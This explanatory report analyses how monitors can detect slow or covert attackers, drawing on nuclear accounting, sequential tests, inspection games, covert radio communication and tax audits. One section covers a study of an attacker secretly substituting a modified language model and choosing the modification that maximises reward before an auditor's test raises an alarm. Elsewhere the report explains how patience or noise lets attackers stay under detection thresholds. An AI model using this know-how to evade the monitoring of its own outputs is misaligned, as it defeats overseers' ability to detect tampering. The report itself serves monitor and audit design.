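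Looking directly for the test with the shortest average detection time changes the problem, as Avenhaus and colleagues explain in the 1985 report. The average has to include cases in which the alarm comes very late, so the monitor has to assume that the tests never end. Over unlimited time, most tests are practically certain to raise a false alarm, so γ has to replace α. Avenhaus and colleagues knew of no test that was best in this setting, as the sum is for a fixed year, and none of the several tests they compared numerically was best in all circumstances. Moustakides's proof for the running-total test fills only part of the gap, because the whole difficulty here is that the attacker chooses the pattern.

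Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, explain the two ways of measuring success by the players' preferences. In their game, the monitor announces its test in advance. If the payoffs don't depend on when an alarm comes, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss matter, and the monitor has no reason to raise an alarm before the last period. In the other case, the game has no fixed end, the monitor prefers to detect a violation early, and the attacker prefers to be caught late. Under suitable assumptions about how the payoffs change over time, the monitor can then judge a test by its average time to an alarm with and without an attack. A monitor's choice between α and γ therefore depends partly on how much it thinks delay matters.

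### Errors that persist

The example assumed independent errors, which partly cancel over a year, but a constant bias in the instruments does not. Argentesi and colleagues simulate a simple plant with one unit of material in stock and one unit flowing in and out in each period. Every measurement has a random error and a constant bias, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the MUF is 0.24 for one period and 3.61 for the sum over 25 periods. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the sum would be only 1.2. Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from the bias, which enters the sum 25 times with the same sign.

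Persistent biases in the inflow and outflow measurements can hide a slow attacker's theft indefinitely. Together, these biases have a standard deviation of 0.14 per period. If the attacker takes 0.14 in every period, the formula gives a detection probability of about 25% after 25 periods at α = 5%. The stolen total and the uncertainty grow at the same rate, so longer monitoring never raises this probability above 26%, however much the attacker eventually takes. Only recalibrating the instruments, or comparing them with independent ones, would prevent the biases from hiding the theft.

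The bias also makes the yearly sum very poor at detecting abrupt losses. Argentesi and colleagues propose testing every unbroken run of periods, which means 325 tests for 25 periods, and combining the results into a single alarm with a false-alarm probability of 5%. In their simulations, this method detected a sudden loss of 0.735 about 53% of the time, whereas the sum over all 25 periods would detect it about 7% of the time. By the theorem, the method must do worse than the sum against the attacker's best pattern, but that advantage matters less when the sum's guaranteed detection probability is itself low.

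### When both sides can change their minds

So far, the attacker has chosen a pattern in advance and kept to it. A real attacker sees some of the same readings as the monitor and may be deterred by a bad one. Avenhaus and Zamir study a two-period game in which both sides can react.

The attacker needs a total of 1. In the first period, the attacker takes an amount m, from 0 to 1. Both sides then see the first MUF value, x(1), and the monitor either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or waits. If the monitor waits, the attacker either takes the remaining 1 − m or retreats and takes nothing more. Both sides then see the second value, x(2), and the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm.

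If the attacker diverts the full amount undetected, the attacker gains 1 and the monitor loses 1. After an alarm, the attacker loses b and the monitor loses a, where a is less than 1. Early detection matters because the monitor loses a further d·m if the attacker takes m in the first period and no alarm follows at once. In the version that Avenhaus and Zamir solve numerically, each side loses as much from a false alarm as from a justified one. This assumption is harsh on the attacker, who loses b even after behaving honestly.

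Both sides provably use thresholds in any equilibrium. The monitor raises an alarm in the first period if the first reading, x(1), is above a threshold c(1). Otherwise, it raises one in the second period if the second reading, x(2), is above a threshold that falls as x(1) rises. The attacker completes the diversion if x(1) is low enough and retreats if it is too high. An attacker who has already taken more will tolerate a higher x(1), since less remains to take.

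If early detection is worth nothing (d = 0) and the attacker can't retreat, the first threshold becomes infinite and the second becomes a constant minus x(1). The monitor then waits until the end and tests x(1) + x(2). This is the sum test of Avenhaus and Jaech, even though the game allows the monitor to stop earlier. If the errors are equally large in both periods, the attacker takes half the total in each period.

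Once d is positive, the equations become too complicated to solve by hand, mainly because the attacker has to randomise over the first amount, which makes one of the unknowns an entire probability distribution. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that no single amount can be part of an equilibrium. If the monitor knew exactly how much the attacker takes in the first period, it would learn nothing about the attacker's behaviour from x(1) and would save its alarm for the second period. The attacker would then prefer to take nothing at first, to keep the second threshold high. But if the monitor expects this, the attacker can do better by taking everything in the first period.

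Avenhaus and Zamir conjecture that the attacker mixes only two plans, behaving honestly throughout and taking a particular amount m before taking the rest. The table shows three of the equilibria they computed in this form, for b = 2 and a = 0.8. The detection probabilities imply a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 in each period, which is as large as the whole amount the attacker needs, so these examples describe badly measured plants.

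| Cost of delay d | First-period threshold c(1) | Amount taken first, m | Attacker diverts | Diversion missed | False alarm if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 0.50 | 61% | 61% | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 60% | 61% | 8.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 0.32 | 59% | 60% | 10.6% |

When delay does more harm, the monitor lowers the threshold for the early alarm from 3.28 to 1.72, so an honest plant sets it off about once in 23 cases instead of about once in 2,000. The attacker responds by moving more of the diversion to the second period, and the chance of a miss hardly changes. Avenhaus and Zamir conclude that d has a large effect on what both sides do and a negligible one on how well the inspection works. That is true of missed diversions, but false alarms increase by a third. In return, less material is gone by the middle of the game.

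The attacker never uses the option to retreat in these equilibria. Suppose the attacker would give up after any reading above some value. A monitor who sees such a reading knows that nothing more will go missing, so it gains nothing by waiting for the second reading. Because delay is harmful, the monitor should raise any alarm immediately. The readings that would make the attacker retreat are therefore the same ones that set off the first alarm, when it is too late to retreat. This result requires that the attacker follow only one plan of diversion and that partial amounts be worthless. The second condition fails for a coffee thief, who can stop halfway and keep the coffee already taken.

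With d = 0.05, raising the penalty b from 0.4 to 2.8 reduces the probability of diversion from 87% to 54%, but the probability that a diversion takes place and goes undetected rises from 12% to 38%, because the monitor uses much less sensitive thresholds. That second probability then falls slowly, to 35% at b = 6. The monitor is still better off with the heavier penalty, mainly because false alarms drop from 50% to 5% as b rises to 2.8.

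The monitor's own loss from an alarm, a, has a different effect. With b = 1.2 and d = 0.05, raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the probability of diversion from 6% to 84% but barely changes the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm. As in the one-round inspection game, the monitor's payoffs determine how often the attacker breaks the rule.

Commitment again removes most of the damage, because the attacker then behaves honestly in equilibrium. For b = 2 and d = 0.2, the monitor's average loss without commitment is 0.63. If it committed to nearly the same thresholds, its only losses would come from false alarms, averaging 0.8 × 8.5%, or about 0.07.

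Avenhaus and Zamir conjecture that similar results hold for more than two periods, with each alarm threshold depending on all earlier readings. With monthly balances over a year, the attacker would have eleven chances to reconsider, compared with one in the two-period case.

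## How much harm a slow attacker can do before the alarm

A state that wants a bomb has to take a certain amount of plutonium, but a coffee thief has no fixed target, because every kilogram has some value. The thief can keep stealing until the alarm. Such an attacker looks for the pace that maximizes harm before detection, which is the pace multiplied by the average time to the alarm. The best pace depends on how the monitor has set the test.

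### A test that knows the pace

The monitor's best case is a running-total test that uses the attacker's true pace. For a change of fixed size, the statistician Gary Lorden showed that the shortest possible average delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. In the notation of the paper on discrete readings by Ramtin and colleagues, the delay for large γ is approximately

log γ / D,

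where log is the natural logarithm and D is the average evidence of an attack that one reading gives. For bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker of pace μ, D = μ²/2, so the delay is about 2 log γ/μ². A monitor who raises γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 gets a hundred times fewer false alarms for a delay only half as long again.

That looks like a bargain, but the formula keeps μ fixed while γ grows. An attacker who knows γ can respond to a larger γ with a slower pace. In their paper on continuous monitoring, Ramtin and colleagues work out what happens then. They model the errors as Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding up many small independent errors. Over a time t, the accumulated error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √t, and the attacker adds μt to it. The monitor adds up the log-likelihood ratio for pace μ, resets it at zero, and raises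 an alarm at h. Two exact formulas describe this test:

γ = 2(e^h − h − 1)/μ²

delay = 2(e^(−h) + h − 1)/μ².

The delay is for an attack that starts when the running total is at zero, which is the worst case for the monitor.

Multiplying the delay by μ gives the harm. Using the first formula to eliminate μ leaves

harm = √(2γ) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)/√(e^h − h − 1).

The fraction depends only on h. It approaches zero when h is very small or very large, and peaks at 0.543 when h is about 2.15. The attacker can therefore do at most about 0.77√γ of harm, by working at a pace of about 3.3/√γ, and the alarm then takes 0.23γ on average to sound. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the maximum harm is of order √γ and occurs at a pace of order 1/√γ. The constants given here are newly calculated from their formulas.

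The logarithm disappears because the delay depends on γμ². If the pace shrinks more slowly than 1/√γ, the delay becomes an ever smaller fraction of γ. At a pace of exactly 1/√γ, the delay is 56% of γ, however large γ becomes. If the pace shrinks faster than that, the delay approaches γ, so the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would have.

A rough argument gives the same square root. After a time t, the thief has taken μt, while the accumulated error is typically about √t. The theft stands out once μt is well above √t, so the thief can hide only about √t by then. Even if the theft goes undetected, a false alarm will end it after a time of about γ, which limits the hidden amount to about √γ.

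With discrete readings, the running total jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and no exact formulas exist. In their later paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the overshoot vanishes as the attacker slows down, because each reading then moves the total very little. The √γ law therefore holds for bell-curve readings too. It also holds when the attacker increases the variance of the readings instead of their average, and when the readings are exponentially distributed.

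The square root depends on harm being proportional to pace. Suppose the harm per reading grows as D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The largest total harm is of order γ^(1−ρ). In ordinary theft, harm is proportional to the pace μ and D is proportional to μ², so ρ = 1/2. If a thief takes the most valuable items first each night, so that harm grows only with the square root of the pace, then ρ = 1/4 and the total grows as γ^(3/4). If harm grows with the square of the pace, slowing down no longer helps the attacker, and the total grows only as log γ.

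### A test tuned to the wrong pace

In practice, the monitor has to choose the test before it knows the pace. Suppose it expects a thief of pace 1, so that the allowance k is 0.5, and sets h = 8.52 to get γ = 10,000. If the real pace is different, the same mathematics gives

delay = 2(e^(−rh) − 1 + rh)/r², with r = 2 × pace − 1.

At pace zero, r = −1 and the formula gives γ. At pace 1, r = 1 and it gives the delay of a correctly tuned test. When the pace is below the allowance of 0.5, r is negative and the alarm goes off only after a chance run of errors.

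The table's figures are this report's own calculations from these formulas, assuming γ = 10,000 and errors with a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time.

| Pace | Delay if the test knows the pace | Harm | Delay if the test expects pace 1 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 | 73 | 36 |
| 0.08 | 821 | 66 | 3,610 | 289 |
| 0.033 | 2,328 | 77 | 6,525 | 215 |
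| 0.01 | 5,636 | 56 | 8,778 | 88 |
| 0.001 | 9,365 | 9 | 9,870 | 10 |

An attacker at pace 1 does about 15 units of harm. A slower attacker can do at most about 77 units against a test tuned to its pace, and about 289 against a test tuned to pace 1.

The gap widens as γ grows. With γ = 1,000,000, the attacker at pace 1 does 24 units of harm, and the best slow attacker does 768, ten times as much as before, against a test tuned to its pace. Against the test tuned to pace 1, the best slow attacker does about 16,700. Harm against a badly tuned test grows almost in proportion to γ, so a monitor who cuts false alarms by raising the threshold alone increases the harm a slow attacker can do by nearly the same factor.

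The monitor can avoid this by tuning its test to a slow attacker. With γ = 10,000, a test tuned to a pace of 0.033 limits the harm to 77 at every constant pace. An attacker at that pace cannot gain by speeding up or slowing down, and no other test with the same γ does better against that attacker. The two choices are therefore an equilibrium, as long as the attacker keeps to a constant pace.

This protection against slow attackers lets fast ones do more harm. An attacker at pace 1 now does 66 units of harm instead of 15, because much more must be stolen to reach the threshold. Running both tests solves most of the problem. If the false-alarm interval is 100,000 for the pace 1 test and about 11,100 for the slow test, the two together give roughly one false alarm per 10,000 units of time. The harm is then at most about 20 at pace 1 and 81 at any constant pace. The fast test can work with only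 a tenth of the false alarms because its delay depends on the logarithm of γ.

An attacker who varies the pace can do much better, especially one who sees the errors before acting. The running total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so any further evidence of innocence is lost. A thief who knows that tonight's till error will push the total to −0.7 can take 0.7 kg at no risk, because the total ends the night at zero either way. By the time of a false alarm, the resets add up to kγ + h on average, with h measured in stolen units. This is about 5,000 units for the test tuned to pace 1 and about 230 for the test tuned to 0.033, and the thief can take all of it without bringing the alarm forward. Ekström and colleagues also assume that the thief knows the natural fluctuations, but their account holder acts on the estimated probability of a thief, which does not reset in this way.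 In most shops, a thief would know at most some of the errors.

### Reward per unit of evidence

Most attacks are more complicated than adding a constant amount to a reading. An attacker might change which items go missing, or how a piece of software behaves, and the monitor then has to compare whole probability distributions, which it can do with a likelihood-ratio test. The monitor divides each observation's probability under an attack by its probability without one, multiplies these ratios together, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

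The evidence from one observation is the logarithm of the ratio. Its average during an attack is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the D in Lorden's formula. D is zero if the attack leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions become easier to tell apart. The alarm sounds once the total evidence reaches log(1/α), which takes about log(1/α)/D observations. With α = 5%, the required total is 3.0. A thief of pace 1 produces an average of 0.5 of evidence per night and lasts about 6 nights, while a thief of pace 0.1 produces 0.005 and lasts about 600.

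Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) build a game on this test in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*. A monitor expects a certain language model, the reference model, to answer a stream of prompts, but an attacker may secretly substitute a modified version. Each response earns the attacker a reward. The monitor sees the prompts and responses, and stops the deployment when its test raises an alarm. The attacker tries to maximize its total reward before the alarm, which the monitor wants to come as early as possible.

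The attacker's average total is the average reward per response multiplied by the average number of responses, or

log(1/α) × (average reward)/(KL divergence).

The monitor's choice of α affects only the first factor, so for every α the attacker's best model is the one with the highest reward per unit of evidence. Harris and colleagues call this highest ratio β*. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes rewarding responses more common without changing any response's probability more than necessary. The monitor's best reply is the likelihood-ratio test between that model and the reference model. These strategies form an equilibrium in the limit of very small α, where the overshoot at the alarm no longer matters.

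The same modified model is also the solution to a standard problem in training language models. Developers often maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence, so that a model learns a new task without drifting too far from its old behaviour. They usually choose β by trial and error. In the game, β* is the weight at which reward and evidence balance. Harris and colleagues find it by bisection. They train a model at the midpoint of an interval, check whether its reward exceeds β times its divergence, keep the half that must contain β*, and repeat.

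### Why the attacker would slow down for ever

The game has an equilibrium only because Harris and colleagues assume that the reference model earns the attacker a negative average reward. Without that assumption, the coffee thief has no best pace, because halving the pace always doubles the total haul. The reward per night is μ and the KL divergence per night is μ²/2, so the ratio of reward to divergence is 2/μ, which grows without limit as μ falls. With α = 5%, a thief who takes 1 kg a night gets about 6 kg in total, one who takes 0.1 kg a night gets 60 kg, and one who takes 0.01 kg a night gets 600 kg over 60,000 nights.

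The harm had a maximum in the earlier calculation because false alarms came at an average interval of γ, and one of them would end even the slowest theft. A test that instead limits α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, to 5% gives an honest employee at least a 95% chance of never setting it off. A very slow thief looks so much like an honest employee that the theft can last almost indefinitely. Whether patience alone can make the harm unlimited therefore depends on whether the test limits α or sets γ. The √γ limit also applies only if the monitor stops the attacker after a false alarm. If the grocer investigates, finds nothing and restarts the test, the slow thief can continue stealing.

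If the thief has a running cost, there is again a best pace. Suppose it costs the thief c per night to keep stealing, perhaps because another job would pay more. The ratio becomes (μ − c)/(μ²/2), which is highest at μ = 2c, where it equals 1/(2c). With c = 0.1 kg and α = 5%, the best pace is 0.2 kg a night. The theft lasts about 150 nights and brings in 30 kg, half of which covers the costs.

The likelihood-ratio test against this thief adds 2c(x − c) each night, where x is that night's shortfall. It therefore subtracts an allowance of c, the pace at which the thief breaks even. A slower thief may never trigger the alarm but loses money every night. A faster thief triggers it sooner, and the higher profit per night exactly offsets the shorter time. Harris and colleagues prove more generally that, against the equilibrium test, every modification with a positive average reward earns the attacker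 the same total, apart from overshoot. The monitor therefore needs to know what the attacker gains and what it costs, but not which modification the attacker will pick.

A minimum useful pace also limits the harm an attacker can do before the alarm. A thief who takes coins from fare boxes cannot take less than one coin, and random audits can make very low paces unprofitable even when the goods are divisible. The attacker then steals at the lowest pace that is still profitable.

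Discounting limits patience in a similar way. If a kilogram loses value at rate r for every unit of time the thief has to wait for it, a theft at constant pace is worth at most pace/r, even if it lasts for ever. A pace close to zero is therefore worth almost nothing. Ekström and colleagues solve their game for a thief of this kind. If the account holder estimates the probability of a thief at p and acts when it reaches b, an active thief can expect a discounted total of

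U(1 − (1 − b)p/(2b(1 − p)))/√(2r),

where U is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. In one of their examples, r = 0.05 and shutting the thief out costs the account holder 3 units. By their formulas, the account holder then acts at b = 68%. The thief can expect 2.2 units if suspicion starts at 50%, 6.1 if it starts at 10%, and 8.9 if it starts at 1%. The pace falls from 0.98 at 1% suspicion to 0.41 at 50%, and to 0.25 just before the account holder acts.

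The factor 1/√(2r) is another square root of a time horizon, since 1/r measures how far ahead the thief looks. If the thief is four times as patient and shutting the thief out costs twice as much, b stays the same and the thief expects to gain twice as much.

### The experiments with Qwen and Llama

Harris and colleagues tested their game on two open language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They had in mind a hosting company that charges by the token, a unit of text. Such a company could secretly train a model to write longer answers than the advertised version does. An outside auditor can see the answers but can't easily check which model produced them.

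Every prompt was "Once upon a time", and longer responses earned higher rewards. To satisfy their assumption, Harris and colleagues subtracted the reference model's average reward and a further margin from each response's reward, so that the unmodified model lost the attacker a small amount per response on average. This margin corresponds to the thief's running cost c.

The attacker and the auditor each ran the search for β* and trained their own modified model. The auditor then tested for its own model, without access to the attacker's. For comparison, Harris and colleagues also ran a test with the attacker's actual model, which no real auditor would have, and a mixture test that averaged the likelihood ratios of models trained at many values of β. The table shows the average number of responses before an alarm, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. All tests used α = 5%, and the averages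 cover 100 trials.

| Model and margin | Test with attacker's model | Test with auditor's model | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00 (0%) | 1.08 (0%) | 1.02 (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49 (4%) | 6.61 (6%) | 20.36 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89 (3%) | 5.31 (1%) | 9.47 (15%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75 (4%) | 4.40 (3%) | 6.23 (9%) |

The auditor's test caught the modified Llama within about seven responses on average, even though the auditor knew only the reference model and the attacker's incentive. This took two to three times as long as a test that used the attacker's real model, so knowing the incentive helped, but not as much as knowing the modification.

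The comparison with the mixture test is less informative. In theory, a mixture of likelihood ratios has the same 5% limit on false alarms as a single ratio, but its false alarm rate was 20% in 100 trials, which is far too high to be chance. Something in the experiment must have broken the assumptions behind that limit.

None of these attackers was slow, since a test that stops after one or two responses must be getting a lot of evidence from each. In theory, a smaller margin should also make the attacker more cautious. In the coffee example, reducing the cost from 0.2 to 0.01 would make the theft last 400 times as long. With Llama, the same reduction in the margin increased the time to an alarm, as predicted, but only from 4.4 to 6.6 responses. The training did not find the nearly invisible modifications that should benefit the attacker most when the margin is small. The experiment therefore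 supports the auditor's test against fairly obvious changes but provides little evidence about patient attackers.

Harris and colleagues also used β* for its other purpose, teaching a model to write longer stories that stay coherent. Another language model graded the stories. The two searches for β* produced models near the bend of the trade-off curve, where further length began to reduce coherence much more. With the same number of training runs, a grid of β values mostly gave models at the extremes for Qwen, and for Llama the developer still had to pick a good one afterwards.

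### Deadlines and the square-root law

Suppose a thief has T nights to steal as much coffee as possible. Whatever total the thief chooses, the monitor gets the highest guaranteed chance of detection by testing the sum of all readings, as in nuclear accounting. If the nightly errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the sum has a standard deviation of √T kg. If the monitor allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and the thief accepts a 25% chance of detection, the thief can take 0.97√T kg, which is 9.7 kg in 100 nights and 19 kg in 400. Quadrupling the number of nights only doubles the total, so the thief has to halve the average nightly amount.

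Radio engineers know this as the square-root law of covert communication. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) considers a sender who wants to reach a receiver without a warden noticing the transmission. The sender has n uses of the channel, each a short period on a given band of frequencies, and the warden measures the total power over all n. Noise alone makes this total vary by an amount proportional to √n, so the sender can hide only about that much extra power. At such low power, the amount of information sent is proportional to the power, so the sender can transmit on the order of √n bits, and the number of bits per use falls towards zero as n grows.

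The sender can spread a weak signal over all the uses, or send a stronger one in about √n randomly chosen uses, which the receiver knows from a shared secret. A coffee thief could likewise steal larger amounts on a few random nights if the grocer tests only the total. A grocer who also looks for single large shortfalls would catch some of these thefts.

The law assumes that the warden knows exactly how noisy the channel normally is. If the noise level fluctuates, the warden has no fixed baseline, and the hidden information can grow in proportion to n. Bash and colleagues note that this holds even if the warden knows an upper limit on the noise. The constant measurement bias in nuclear accounts helps a slow attacker in the same way.

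The law also fails if the warden allows some traffic, because a sender who can imitate permitted messages doesn't need to hide in the noise. If the warden receives the signal without any noise, the sender can't hide anything.

Uncertainty about timing raises the limit by less. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (Wang, Arumugam and Bloch, 2024) studies a sender who picks one of L time slots at random, each with n channel uses. The number of hidden bits can then grow as √(n log L) instead of √n, as long as L grows more slowly than exponentially with n. Increasing the number of slots from 100 to 10,000 doubles log L, which raises the limit by about 40%. With exponentially many slots, the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n. Random timing helps a sender who has only a short time to transmit. A sender who could use all L slots would do better to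 spread the message over them, since √(nL) is much larger than √(n log L).

In these models, the warden decides after the transmission ends. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead considers a warden who tests continuously. The sender chooses both power and duration to transmit as much as possible while keeping the chance of finishing without an alarm above a fixed level, such as 95%. Because the sender stops voluntarily, the paper measures risk by this chance rather than by the average time to an alarm.

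For a single-reading test, the chance of finishing n steps without an alarm is

(1 − γ^(−1/(1+q)))^n,

where q is the sender's power relative to the noise. With γ = 500 and a required chance of 95%, the sender could transmit for 25 steps at almost no power. By this formula, the best plan is to transmit for only eight or nine steps at a little over a fifth of the noise power. Even a silent sender would face false alarms, so every extra step uses up some of the permitted 5% without transmitting anything by itself. A very cautious sender cannot transmit at all: one step at zero power already carries a risk of 1 in 500.

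Huang and colleagues find the same pattern numerically for the running-total test, where transmissions of intermediate length do better than very short or very long ones. The best time to start is soon after a reset, as it is for the coffee thief. Huang and colleagues could not solve the full game, in which the warden designs the best test against the sender's chosen power and duration. They describe the warden's part as an open problem for transmissions longer than one step.

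### Harms that the average leaves out

Against the test designed for pace 1, a thief of pace 0.08 takes 289 units on average, but the amount varies widely because the chance of an alarm in the next hour hardly depends on how long the theft has lasted. The thief has about one chance in seven of taking more than twice the average. If the real danger begins at a total of 100 units, as it might with material for a weapon, the thief reaches it about 71% of the time. A monitor who worries about a particular total should calculate the probability of reaching it instead of the average harm.

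The formulas also include only harm done before the alarm. A thief who copies a customer list can keep using it after being caught, and a hidden fault in a machine keeps causing damage until someone finds and repairs it. The total harm then depends on the time to repair as well as the time to the alarm. The formulas also omit harm that never affects the measured quantity, because the test cannot detect it at any pace.

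The largest gap concerns a single irreversible act. An attacker who needs only one step gains nothing by going slowly, and the monitor has only one reading to judge by. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that, for a given γ, the single-reading test gives a one-step attack the lowest chance of escaping detection. With γ = 10,000 and normally distributed errors, the test's threshold is 3.7 standard deviations, so an act that shifts the reading by 5 standard deviations escapes about 10% of the time.

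Detection may still come too late. Ekström and colleagues exclude sudden large thefts from their model because a jump in an otherwise continuous balance would reveal the thief at once, and the account holder would then act immediately. Acting immediately protects the money only if the account holder can block the transfer before it goes through. Otherwise the money is gone even though the alarm is certain, and lowering the threshold only makes punishment more likely. To limit the harm, the monitor has to hold each action until it has checked the reading, so every false alarm delays an honest action.

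## Random audits compared with fixed thresholds

A thief who halves the pace leaves half as much evidence for a threshold test while stealing the same total. With random audits, slowing down increases the risk. If the grocer searches bags on randomly chosen nights and a search finds any stolen coffee, however little, a small theft is as risky as a large one. A thief who halves the pace must steal on twice as many nights to take the same total, which doubles the total risk.

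### Combining the two

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the chance of detection per night is

a + b × pace²,

where a is the chance of a random search and b measures the sensitivity of the threshold test. Stealing a total of H at a constant pace takes H/pace nights, so the risk per unit of harm is

a/pace + b × pace.

The first term falls as the thief speeds up, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at a pace of √(a/b), where the terms are equal and add up to 2√(ab). If the chance of detection is the same every night, the thief steals all of H undetected with probability e^(−H × risk per unit).

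The table shows a thief's chances of stealing 100 kg when a = 0.001 and b = 0.1. This value of a means one search in 1,000 nights on average, and this value of b means the threshold test alone would catch a thief of pace 1 after about ten nights on average.

| Pace (kg a night) | Nights needed | Escapes the threshold test alone | Escapes the searches alone | Escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 0.01% | 90% | under 0.01% |
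| 0.3 | 333 | 5% | 72% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 0.03 | 3,333 | 74% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 90% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With both searches and the threshold test in place, the thief's lowest possible risk of being caught is 13.5%, which they get by taking 0.1 kg a night. Without searches (a = 0), the thief can make the risk as small as they like by slowing down. Without the threshold test (b = 0), the thief would take all 100 kg in one night, at a risk of 0.1%.

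The thief's lowest risk is proportional to the square root of ab, so the monitor has to quadruple either a or b to double it. Going from one search in 1,000 nights to four cuts the thief's best chance of success from 13.5% to 1.8%. If searches and sensitivity each have a cost proportional to their amount, the monitor should spend half its budget on each.

The average haul before detection is pace/(a + b × pace²), which is at most 1/(2√(ab)), or 50 kg in this example. Replacing a with the false alarm rate, 1/γ, gives the √γ law again. A random search therefore limits slow theft in the same way as a false alarm does, but an honest employee passes the search.

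The formula is only an approximation. A running total takes time to reach its threshold, so the chance of an alarm is not constant, and a thief who pauses can let the total fall back.

An audit can catch attackers that a fixed threshold misses only if its timing is independent of the threshold test. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a common arrangement in enforcement against price-fixing, in which regulators continuously screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns and audit more closely once the evidence passes a threshold. Such audits can confirm a suspicion and help avoid false accusations, but an attacker who moves slowly enough to stay below the threshold is never audited.

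### Audits that miss small violations

A real search may miss a few beans in a pocket. Let q be the chance that a search finds the theft, which may depend on the pace. The searches then add a × q/pace to the risk per unit of harm. As the thief slows down, this contribution grows without limit if q falls more slowly than the pace, and levels off at a fixed value if q falls in proportion to the pace. If q falls faster than the pace, the contribution shrinks to zero, and a patient thief is safe again.

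The next table, also calculated for this report, keeps a = 0.001 and b = 0.1. It shows the thief's best chance of stealing 100 kg with unlimited time and with a deadline of 2,500 nights.

| What a search finds | Unlimited time | 2,500 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Any theft | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Any theft of at least 0.05 kg, smaller ones in proportion to size | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Any theft of at least 0.2 kg, smaller ones in proportion to size | 61% | 41% |
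| Any theft of at least 0.2 kg, smaller ones in proportion to size squared | close to 100% | 61% |
| Any theft of at least 0.05 kg, smaller ones never | close to 100% | 67% |
| Nothing (no searches) | close to 100% | 67% |

The second row shows that a search doesn't have to be perfect. The thief gains nothing if the search always finds thefts of at least half of √(a/b), which is 0.05 kg here, and the chance of finding smaller thefts falls only in proportion to their size. A search that never finds thefts below 0.05 kg is much worse. In the fifth row, the thief stays below that amount each night, so the searches have no effect. They regain their full value if the thief has fewer than 2,000 nights, because the thief then has to take more than 0.05 kg a night to reach 100 kg.

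The audit in the fourth row is just another noisy measurement, such as weighing the bin on a better scale. Its evidence grows with the square of the pace, so for small thefts it only raises b from 0.1 to 0.125. To stop a slow attacker, an audit has to look for evidence that doesn't shrink with the square of the amount stolen, such as coffee in a bag or a forged entry in the books.

Economic theory also supports rare, thorough checks. In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), an employer chooses both how to monitor a worker and how to employ them. The best monitoring produces rare but informative signals at random times. If the employer wants effort throughout, the signals are bad news that leads to immediate dismissal, and they become rarer and more precise over time.

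### Choosing whom to audit

Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared two audit rules that a tax authority might announce and then have to follow. Under a cutoff rule, the authority audits everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody above it. Under a random rule, it chooses whom to audit without regard to reported income. Reinganum and Wilde proved that the random rule never does better than the best cutoff rule, whether taxes are lump sums or proportional to income. With lump-sum taxes and fines, cutoff rules are also the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

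Suppose 900 of 1,000 taxpayers each owe a tax of 1, while the other 100 are poor and owe nothing. Anyone who falsely claims to be poor pays the tax plus a fine of 4 if audited, so an audit probability of 20% is enough to deter lying. Auditing 20% of all taxpayers takes 200 audits. Auditing everyone who claims to be poor takes only 100, because nobody else could be lying. Auditing a random 20% of them deters lying just as well and takes only 20.

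The argument for randomising within the suspicious group applies whenever a liar who gets caught ends up worse off than an honest taxpayer. Auditing everyone in the group then deters more than it needs to, so the authority can lower the probability of an audit and save money without tempting anyone to lie. If a caught liar only had to pay the tax owed, the authority would have to check every claim in the group to deter lying.

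*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, describes a further improvement by Kim Border and Joel Sobel. In their model, taxpayers don't mind risk, and the authority sets taxes and fines as well as audit rates. Under the best scheme, the probability of an audit falls as reported income rises, and people whose audits show that they told the truth get a rebate. Border did not expect rebates to become law, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing.

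Cutoff rules have the same weakness as alarm thresholds. According to the Caltech article, people with high incomes can understate them down to the cutoff without any risk. The case for cutoffs also depends on how informative the data are. In the tax example, cheats have to report low incomes, so the authority knows to audit those reports. A slow thief's readings look almost the same as an honest employee's, so a rule based on them can barely tell the two apart.

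Cutoffs and random audits also appear together when audits are limited or expensive. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers several people who each want as much as possible of some good, and a monitor who can audit only a fixed number of them. The monitor does best by setting a cutoff, auditing at random among those who report more than the cutoff, and adjusting how much people receive so that no one gains by lying.

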